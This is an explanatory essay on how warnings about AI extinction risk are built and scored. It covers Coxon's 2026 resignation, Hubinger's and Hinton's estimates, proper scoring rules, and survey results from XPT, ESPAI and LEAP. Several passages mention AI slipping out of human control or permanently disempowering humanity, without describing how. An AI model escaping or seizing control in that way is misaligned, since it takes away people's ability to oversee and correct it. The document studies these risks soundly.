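# Why warnings about unchecked AI are hard to evaluate

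## What a warning about AI claims and how a forecast is scored

For some years, researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a loss from which humanity never recovers. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom). People differ on the exact event and the date, and their estimates range from far below 1% to more than 50%. Someone who issues a warning goes further than a forecaster by claiming that a severe harm is likely enough to call for action, and often adds that the harm will come only if nobody acts.

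This specialised subject reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on the social platform X that he was resigning. He had spent three years as a researcher at two leading AI developers, OpenAI and then Anthropic. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, said his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were racing towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) states his argument more carefully than most coverage did. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, but he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers see the hazard and carry on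 because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

Within a day, Evan Hubinger backed him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. He wrote that he and his colleagues do believe AI could kill all humans, and said of the probability, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that the number is his own estimate, not an official company one.

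On 9 September the BBC programme Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about the figure. Hinton said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he then called it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%.

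Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) said that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" and that Congress should pay attention to them anyway. The first claim is a bit too sweeping, because some parts of a warning can be appraised today. Breaking a warning into its separate claims helps show which ones.

### Five parts of a testable claim

A claim about the future is testable when it has an event, a date, a condition, a probability and grounds. Hubinger's sentence is a good example because it is more definite than most, though it still has gaps.

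The event is the clearest part of Hubinger's forecast, since "kill all humans" means extinction. His colleague Samuel Marks, in the same exchange, spoke more broadly of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which reports Amodei's figure, describes "doom" as a catch-all that covers both people who use AI as a weapon and systems that slip out of human control. Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% refer to different events, so comparing them doesn't show that Amodei is more worried. Even Hubinger's wording doesn't settle whether AI would be the killer if a terrorist group used it to design a pathogen that killed everybody.

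Hubinger's date is "within the next decade", which most naturally means by September 2036. Coxon's is "by the end of the decade", which means around 2030. Readers confused the two almost at once. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly, then a few lines later gives his figure as a chance of destruction by 2030. The error is substantial, because if a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4.4%. Hubinger presumably puts it lower still, since he rates the risk from present models as low and worries about future ones.

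He states no condition, so a listener can't tell whether he already allowed for the chance that governments or companies step in, or assumed that they carry on as now. A later post, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, gives part of the answer. He is worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon was more explicit about what might change the outcome. In The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he names agreements between US companies on the pace of development, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable.

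"More than 10%" gives only a minimum probability. It fits a belief of 11% as well as a belief of 90%, and no scoring method can grade a range that wide. It is still much more informative than "could". Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone is compatible with a one-in-a-million chance, and nearly everyone in the dispute would grant a chance that small.

The grounds are the least developed part of these warnings. MyJoyOnline noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, made the related complaint that Coxon accused the companies of recklessness without producing documents or specific incidents from inside them. But Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superhuman AI would be lethal, told a CNN reporter that the details don't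 matter because a self-improving system would find methods beyond human imagination. In the same story, which Scripps News carried, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University called this handwaving and asked for a chain of physical evidence before anyone legislates. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute asked that the claims be falsifiable.

Soares is partly right. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. But that confidence comes from a long record of beginners losing to grandmasters, and no such record exists for superintelligences. Without a mechanism or a record, the warning rests on a general argument about intelligence and goals. That argument can be respectable, but it gives listeners very little to check.

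### Size of effect and chance of harm

Public debate tends to conflate how large AI's effect on society will be, including whether it will match or exceed that of electricity, with how likely AI is to cause severe harm. Coxon's thread mixes claims about size (systems that can hack anything and revolutionise any field overnight) with a claim about harm ("kill us all"). Hinton separates the two more clearly. According to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), he described two possible futures in the Newsnight interview, a very good one in which people learn to deal with the dangers in time and a very bad one in which they don't. AI has an enormous effect in both, so his confidence that it will matter a great deal does not by itself lead to a 10% risk estimate.

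Combining the chance that superintelligence arrives with the chance that it then kills everyone can hide large disagreements. Suppose one person gives an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives within a decade and a 12.5% chance that it kills everyone if it does, while another gives 20% and 50%. If we ignore other ways AI could cause extinction, both get a total of 10%. But they disagree widely about both probabilities, and evidence that AI progress is speeding up should change their totals by very different amounts.

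### What a personal probability means

Shendruk objects that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that meteorologists can rely on physics and centuries of weather data, and aviation analysts on a hundred years of flights, whereas nobody has measured or calculated anything about extinction by AI. This describes p(doom) accurately. Hinton himself told CNN that people who give such numbers are reporting a gut feeling, in a remark quoted by IBTimes Australia.

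A subjective probability is still meaningful, because it measures how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability considers it exactly as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. This does not imply that ten comparable worlds exist or that anybody has counted how many ended badly. A set of such probabilities must also obey rules that anyone can check immediately, and breaking them is a mistake whatever happens later. For example, someone who gives more than 10% to AI causing human extinction within ten years must give at least as much to it doing so within twenty. They must also give at least as much to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, because extinction would include that.

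The scoring rules don't determine which probability to forecast, which is why Hinton's two remarks are difficult to reconcile. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is unclear why 1% would be very foolish and 10% acceptable. The charitable reading is that a 1% figure means 99% confidence in survival, and that so much confidence needs its own justification. That seems fair, but the same objection applies to high estimates of the risk.

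Hinton puts the chance of extinction over the coming decades at 10% to 20% in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on his October interview with the Guardian. He says he is not predicting anything and wants to convey that something very serious could really happen. He compares the risk to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. A number used like this informs a decision by marking the risk as too large to accept, and for that purpose 10% and 20% are much the same. Axios makes a similar observation about the AI companies, where a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside the companies hear it as an engineer's failure rate. To grade the speaker's accuracy, a listener needs to know which meaning the speaker intended, since only a number offered as a forecast can be scored.

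### Resolution, calibration and scores

A forecast can be scored only after its question is resolved, meaning settled by a stated rule once the outcome is known. "Will it rain on Friday?" cannot be resolved until someone specifies the place, the gauge and the minimum amount of rain. Hubinger's claim is easy to resolve if it turns out to be false, because anyone alive in September 2036 can record that it did not happen.

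A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is. If someone gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or the event may have been the one in ten that should happen. Measuring calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, takes many resolved forecasts. If a forecaster is calibrated, events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and events given a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten.

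Calibration alone is cheap. Take a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who announces 30% every morning has perfect calibration and is no help to anyone with a picnic to plan. A better one announces 90% on 20 of the days, of which 18 turn out wet, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 do. Her calibration is just as perfect, and she can also tell likely days from unlikely ones. The usual name for that skill is discrimination. (Some textbooks call it resolution too, which is a nuisance.)

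The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Over the hundred days in the rainy town, the forecaster who always announces 30% averages 0.21 and her rival averages 0.12.

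Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely but considers announcing 100% for effect. By her own estimate, reporting 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 100% has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. Without squaring, the expected scores would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do better by overstating. A proper scoring rule is one that gives a forecaster the best expected score when she reports her true belief.

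The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. It differs from the Brier score mostly for probabilities near 0 or 1, which are the ones at issue in the argument about extinction.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not |
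|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made the forecast in the bottom row when he said there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday, as reported by Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. If the event happens, a 0% forecast scores barely worse than a 1% forecast under the Brier score, but under the logarithmic score it gets an infinite penalty that no later success can offset. Taken literally, a 0% forecast means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. That is hard to defend for any event that is logically possible, though Huang may only have meant "negligible". Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) gives his claim as virtually no chance of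 extinction by 2030. With that date, it doesn't contradict Hubinger's claim, since a person could expect virtually no risk before 2030 and a good deal of risk in the six years after.

If humanity still exists in 2036, a 10% forecast will have scored 0.01 and a 1% forecast 0.0001 (right-hand side of the table). Both scores are excellent, and the difference between them is far too small to show from one question which forecaster judged better.

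### Domain experts and superforecasters

"Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Huang said of Hinton's figure. His jibe touches on a real problem, since two groups claim authority over such numbers on different grounds.

A domain expert is a person with professional knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. Hubinger, Coxon and Hinton all qualify. Their authority comes from understanding how the systems work and, for people inside the companies, from seeing models before the public does. For that reason, Axios thought it reckless to ignore them. But insiders also have interests, and sceptics suspect that talk of extinction makes the product look all-powerful. Hinton has suggested that Nvidia gains from rapid AI development. Forlini, citing Axios, reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, which weakens the suspicion of self-interest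 in his case.

A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accuracy on short-range forecasting questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues coined the term for the top scorers in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Superforecasters need no special knowledge of AI. They earn the title through scores like those in the table, over many resolved questions, most of which closed within about a year.

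Knowing a technology and forecasting what society will do with it are separate skills, and one of Hinton's own predictions is an example. In 2016 he predicted that within about five years radiologists would no longer be reading scans. The prediction had an event and a rough date, so anyone could check it, and it was wrong. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he calls it a bad prediction and gives as his first reason that demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when scans become easier to read. This is a fact about medicine that he would not have learned from his expertise in neural networks. One miss is too few to establish Hinton's calibration, and superforecasters have no comparable record on questions that take ten years to resolve.

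## What different groups of experts forecast

Hubinger's 10% and Huang's 0% are individual estimates. Since 2022, several teams have surveyed groups of people about AI catastrophe, and the results show how typical such estimates are.

Three projects supply most of the numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast better, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and domain experts argued about the dangers of the coming century. Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends new questions to a standing panel every month. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest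 round. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

Three smaller efforts also gathered experts' views. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field of extinction risk, surveyed the people due to attend. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, and Omni reported the results in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a group of experts answers questions over several rounds.

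| Source | Who answered | When | How many | Event | By | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | Superforecasters | June–Oct 2022 | 88 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% | Both XPT groups together: about 0.0001% to 37% (5th to 95th percentile, zeros left out) |
| XPT | AI domain experts | June–Oct 2022 | 29 | Same | 2100 | 3% | See row above |
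| ESPAI 2023 | Published AI researchers | Oct 2023 | 1,321 (of 2,778) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| ESPAI 2024 | Published AI researchers | Dec 2024 | 1,580 in the survey | Same | No date | 10% | Middle half 1% to 25%; mean 18.3% |
| Delphi study | International AI experts | Late 2025 | 272 | Catastrophic outcome, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2030 | No single figure | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks if business continues as usual |
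| Summit survey | AI safety leaders | Feb 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | Middle half 14% to 50%; range 5% to 95% |
| LEAP Wave 9 | Experts | May–June 2026 | Panel of 339 | One AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | Other groups' medians: superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| Svenska Dagbladet | Nordic researchers and experts | Date not given | 50 | AI causes extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control | 2050 | None in Omni's summary | From "low" to 60–80%; some gave no estimate |

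The medians range from 0.38% to 62%, but much of that difference comes from the questions asked. Neither LEAP's figure nor the Delphi study's is a p(doom), because both cover events much smaller than extinction. LEAP's 62% is for an event that could be a cyberattack costing $100 billion, even if nobody died. The Delphi study's examples set a far higher threshold for deaths, at one million, but the same threshold for financial losses.

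The other rows are less alike than they look. The XPT question counted only outcomes in which AI wiped out humanity or reduced it to fewer than 5,000 people. ESPAI, the summit survey and Svenska Dagbladet also counted a permanent loss of human control, which everyone might survive. Someone who expects AI to take permanent control but leave people unharmed should give a probability near zero on the XPT and a high one on the other three. One summit respondent, for example, put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

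The summit question also never mentions AI, so respondents were free to include nuclear war, and at least one did. Unlike the summit question, ESPAI's has no deadline, which should push its answers up.

The same person could therefore give 3% to the XPT question and 10% to the ESPAI question without contradiction, and the AI experts in the XPT may not disagree with the researchers ESPAI surveyed. The table allows only two direct comparisons, one between superforecasters and AI experts within the XPT and the other between ESPAI 2023 and ESPAI 2024.

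### The tournament of 2022

The XPT began in June 2022 with 169 participants, who stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked in teams over four stages to refine their individual forecasts and written reasons. The institute offered experts and superforecasters money to share what they knew and try to persuade each other.

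A Brier score for a forecast about 2100 would come too late to pay most participants, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Those who predicted these groups' answers most closely scored highest, and good written rationales could also win prizes. The method assumes that people who accurately predict the views of a well-informed group also tend to forecast events accurately. Hadshar cites evidence of such a link for short-range questions, but says it is unclear whether it extends to long-range ones.

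The method has a weakness, which is that it rewards knowledge of other forecasters. Superforecasters did better at it than experts, but their advantage came from predicting one another's forecasts. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their advantage may only show that they know each other.

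The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much. For 2050 the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%, a factor of nearly 40. For 2030 they were 0.0001% and 0.02%, a factor of 200. The ratio shrinks for later dates, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about timing. Forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all tasks, also suggest this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and experts gave 9%.

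Timing was not the whole of it, though. After the tournament the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered this follow-up raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So even when both groups took AGI for granted, the experts' estimate was six times as high. (The follow-up question did not spell out what counts as extinction, so the increases are approximate.)

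The institute also asked about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median probability of this happening by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. In 2026, LEAP's experts put the probability of a very similar event at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

The superforecasters gave low probabilities but did not dismiss the danger. They put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38%, about five times their figure for extinction by nuclear war, although they considered nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything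 on such risks, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear weapons first and AI second.

The two groups still disagreed after the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants and even though participants were offered money for persuading others. This is striking because they had months to argue, a reason to listen and access to each other's written arguments.

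Some of the explanation may be mundane. Participants who commented on the announcement complained of slow, text-only discussion among a dozen mostly anonymous users. One said feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another reader pointed to dropout rates of 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who signed up and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. There is some support for this, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

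Tournament participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Their estimates for AI may partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is. If so, arguments about AI alone will not shift those estimates far.

The groups' track records so far also do not show which one to trust. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

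### Published AI researchers

The XPT's 3% figure comes from 29 AI experts. ESPAI is much larger: its 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes it as the largest survey of its kind. AI Impacts split several versions of the extinction question among the respondents. Its *FAQ* gives a median of 5% for every version except one, which had a median of 10%.

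In the 2024 round, the median for the general version rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Saying that researchers' fear had doubled would therefore overstate the change a little. People tend to give round numbers for probabilities of this kind, so a modest number of them switching from 5% to 10% can move the median by the same amount.

The spread of the researchers' answers is more informative than the median. Richard Hanania, a political writer, gives the 2024 median as 10%, with a quarter of the researchers answering 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more. He takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything, which leaves a non-expert with no consensus to defer to. He is right that the researchers disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Their lower quartile is near the superforecasters' median and their upper quartile equals the AI safety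 leaders' median, so the middle half of their answers covers most of the gap between those two groups.

The disagreement is narrower on other questions. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts found that 68% of participants thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. ESPAI defines HLMI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Nearly half of that 68% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Many of the participants whose answers produced the 5% median are therefore hopeful about AI, and a newspaper that presents them as predicting doom misrepresents them.

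They also expect HLMI much sooner than their colleagues once did. In 2016 the surveyed researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. In later rounds the date for a 50% chance was 2059, then 2047, and in December 2024 it was 2042, according to Portfolio. That date was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 18 years away in the 2024 survey.

### The panel that answers every month

A single survey shows what people thought at one moment. Ezra Karger, an economist who works on the institute's surveys, compares forecasts of catastrophe to forecasts of inflation, which surveys have collected regularly since the 1960s. He argues that if people are going to keep debating existential risks, somebody should track how their beliefs change. LEAP applies this idea to AI.

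The institute's panel started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, and it weights the public's answers to match the country's population.

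Profession made surprisingly little difference to the forecasts. In the first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between types of expert and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not reliably more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in the industry were not reliably more excited. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between individual experts, and the other half to the uncertainty each expert expresses about their own answer. It also reports that the vast majority of the forecasts fall far short of claims by the heads of AI companies that superintelligence is imminent.

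### How large an effect the panel expects

In its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first wave. It asked panelists to place AI's effect by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 for those of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 for those of the millennium, such as agriculture. Technologies at each of these levels are about ten times rarer than those at the level below. Level 10 is for changes of the epoch, such as the rise of humans. The scale measures only the size of the impact, so AI could reach Level 10 by ending disease or by ending humanity.

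In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists divided 100% across the levels. Experts put an average of 35% on Level 8, 24% on Level 9 and 11% on Level 10, for a total of 70% on an effect on the scale of electricity or greater within 14 years. The superforecasters' averages were almost the same, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%, for a total of about 66%. Four years earlier, the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts had differed by a factor of eight in their forecasts of extinction.

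These expectations have grown since the summer of 2025, when the experts' weight on Level 8 and above was 63%. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered Level 8 the most likely result rose from 38% to 53%. But about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that.

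The panel also forecast the arrival of AGI, defined as an AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

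Among experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. The public, the least optimistic group, also expected the smallest effect, with a mean level of 7.25, so a simple scale from "AI is hype" to "AI will change everything" can't capture how the groups differ.

More than two in five experts did not predict a positive effect, and even the 57.5% who did were not uniformly optimistic. In the same wave, 68.4% of experts expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships.

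### Smaller harms and larger benefits

Forecasters can be optimistic about AI's overall effect and still expect serious accidents. In Wave 9 (19 May to 10 June 2026), LEAP asked how likely it is that a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median probabilities of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

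Here the superforecasters, who had given the lowest estimates of extinction in the XPT, gave the highest estimate of harm. These estimates are consistent, because there are far more ways for a widely used technology to kill 50 people than for anything to kill everyone. Panelists most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, with military systems next. If such an event happens, both groups see a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes in 2031 or earlier. This is therefore one of the few forecasts in the dispute about harm that people can check fairly soon.

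Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If the question had been worded more loosely, people would have disagreed about whether this order counted. It did not count, because the question required a restriction on the first public release and both models were already out.

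A survey wave on AI's benefits followed in June and July 2026. Like the questions about catastrophe, its questions assumed either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* compares the forecasts for the two cases. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 is 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. With rapid progress, experts also expect economic growth in advanced economies to more than double, to 5% a year in 2050.

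Yet the panel expects people to feel much the same about their lives. The world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advances. Panelists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had changed the average much.

### Where the high estimates are

Many experts and superforecasters expect AI to have large effects, but some groups are far more likely than others to assign a high probability to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

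Some of the highest forecasts come from individual researchers at the AI companies. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, though the cited statement gives no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These personal estimates became news partly because they were high, so they are a poor guide to what the researchers' colleagues think.

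People who choose to hear about the subject also give high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard University event, who answered an adapted version of the ESPAI question before it began. That is about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The audience was self-selected, and the adapted question added a remark about "unimpeded" development, which could have pushed answers up.

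The Nordic survey shows similar clustering on a small scale. According to Omni, the most pessimistic answers came from three mathematics professors, all at Chalmers in Gothenburg, who put the risk by 2050 at between 60% and 80%. Other respondents called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said too little is known to give any estimate, so a median would have to leave them out. Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken* reports that Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University, said on Swedish television that the risk is low but can't be excluded.

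Researchers split in much the same way when they aren't asked for a probability. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5% expected a fairly good or very good long-term effect on humanity and 9.7% an extremely negative one. But 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The survey is not in the table because "very plausible" and "major risk" are too loose to convert into a p(doom).

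The 59 AI safety leaders had the highest median probability for an existential catastrophe of any group in the table, at 25%. Their mean was 34%, and nine of them gave 70% or more. Their lower quartile, 14%, is above the median for ESPAI's researchers. High figures are to be expected from this group because people who consider the risk negligible rarely work on reducing it, and the organisers warned that their sample probably leans towards people who think the risk is high. The figures also cover only those who agreed to share their answers. One critic complained that the invitations had favoured a single circle of like-minded people, which he guessed accounts for about 30% of the thinking on AI safety.

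None of this shows that the 25% estimate is wrong. People may be drawn to the field by what they know as well as by temperament, and those who study a danger for years may see something that others miss. Some researchers outside AI safety also give estimates this high. In ESPAI 2024, 26% of the 1,489 researchers who answered one of the extinction questions gave a probability of at least 25%. That is nearly 400 people, far more than attended the summit, though they are a minority in their field.

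The safety leaders also expect AGI early, with a median forecast of 2033 for systems that can automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025, including manual ones. Within the group, respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in the expected date account for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

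## Why expecting transformation does not settle the question of danger

Differences in when the safety leaders expect AGI explain very little of their disagreement about danger. Much of the rest presumably comes from their differing views on what powerful AI will do and how well society will cope with it.

### Pace and danger in one formula

Suppose that AI progress up to 2030 will be either rapid or slow. The probability of a catastrophe is then

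P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe given rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe given slow)

P(rapid) and P(slow) add up to 100% and reflect how fast a forecaster expects AI to advance. The other two terms are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities of one event if another happens, and they reflect how dangerous the forecaster expects AI to be.

LEAP's ninth wave asked for both conditional forecasts. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers and nothing more. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The catastrophe is again the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, with AI as the direct cause. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the experts:

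| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In the figures for 2100, the risk is 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is not. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance gets a total risk of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Someone who gives it an 80% chance gets 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. With these figures, the total stays between 2% and 10% whatever chance someone gives rapid progress.

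Now keep the 80% chance of rapid progress and change the danger instead.

| Chance of rapid progress | Danger if rapid | Danger if slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 8.4% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 50% | 2% | 40.4% |

The last two people agree completely about how fast AI will advance, and one of them gives fifty times the other's probability of catastrophe. (Someone who puts the danger at 0.5% with rapid progress would presumably put it below 2% with slow progress, which would make the gap wider still.)

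The comparison is a bit unfair because it varies the danger by a factor of 100 and the pace by a factor of four, but beliefs about danger do vary that much. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a 2023 study of two groups that gave almost the same probability to powerful AI this century, but whose probabilities of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 100.

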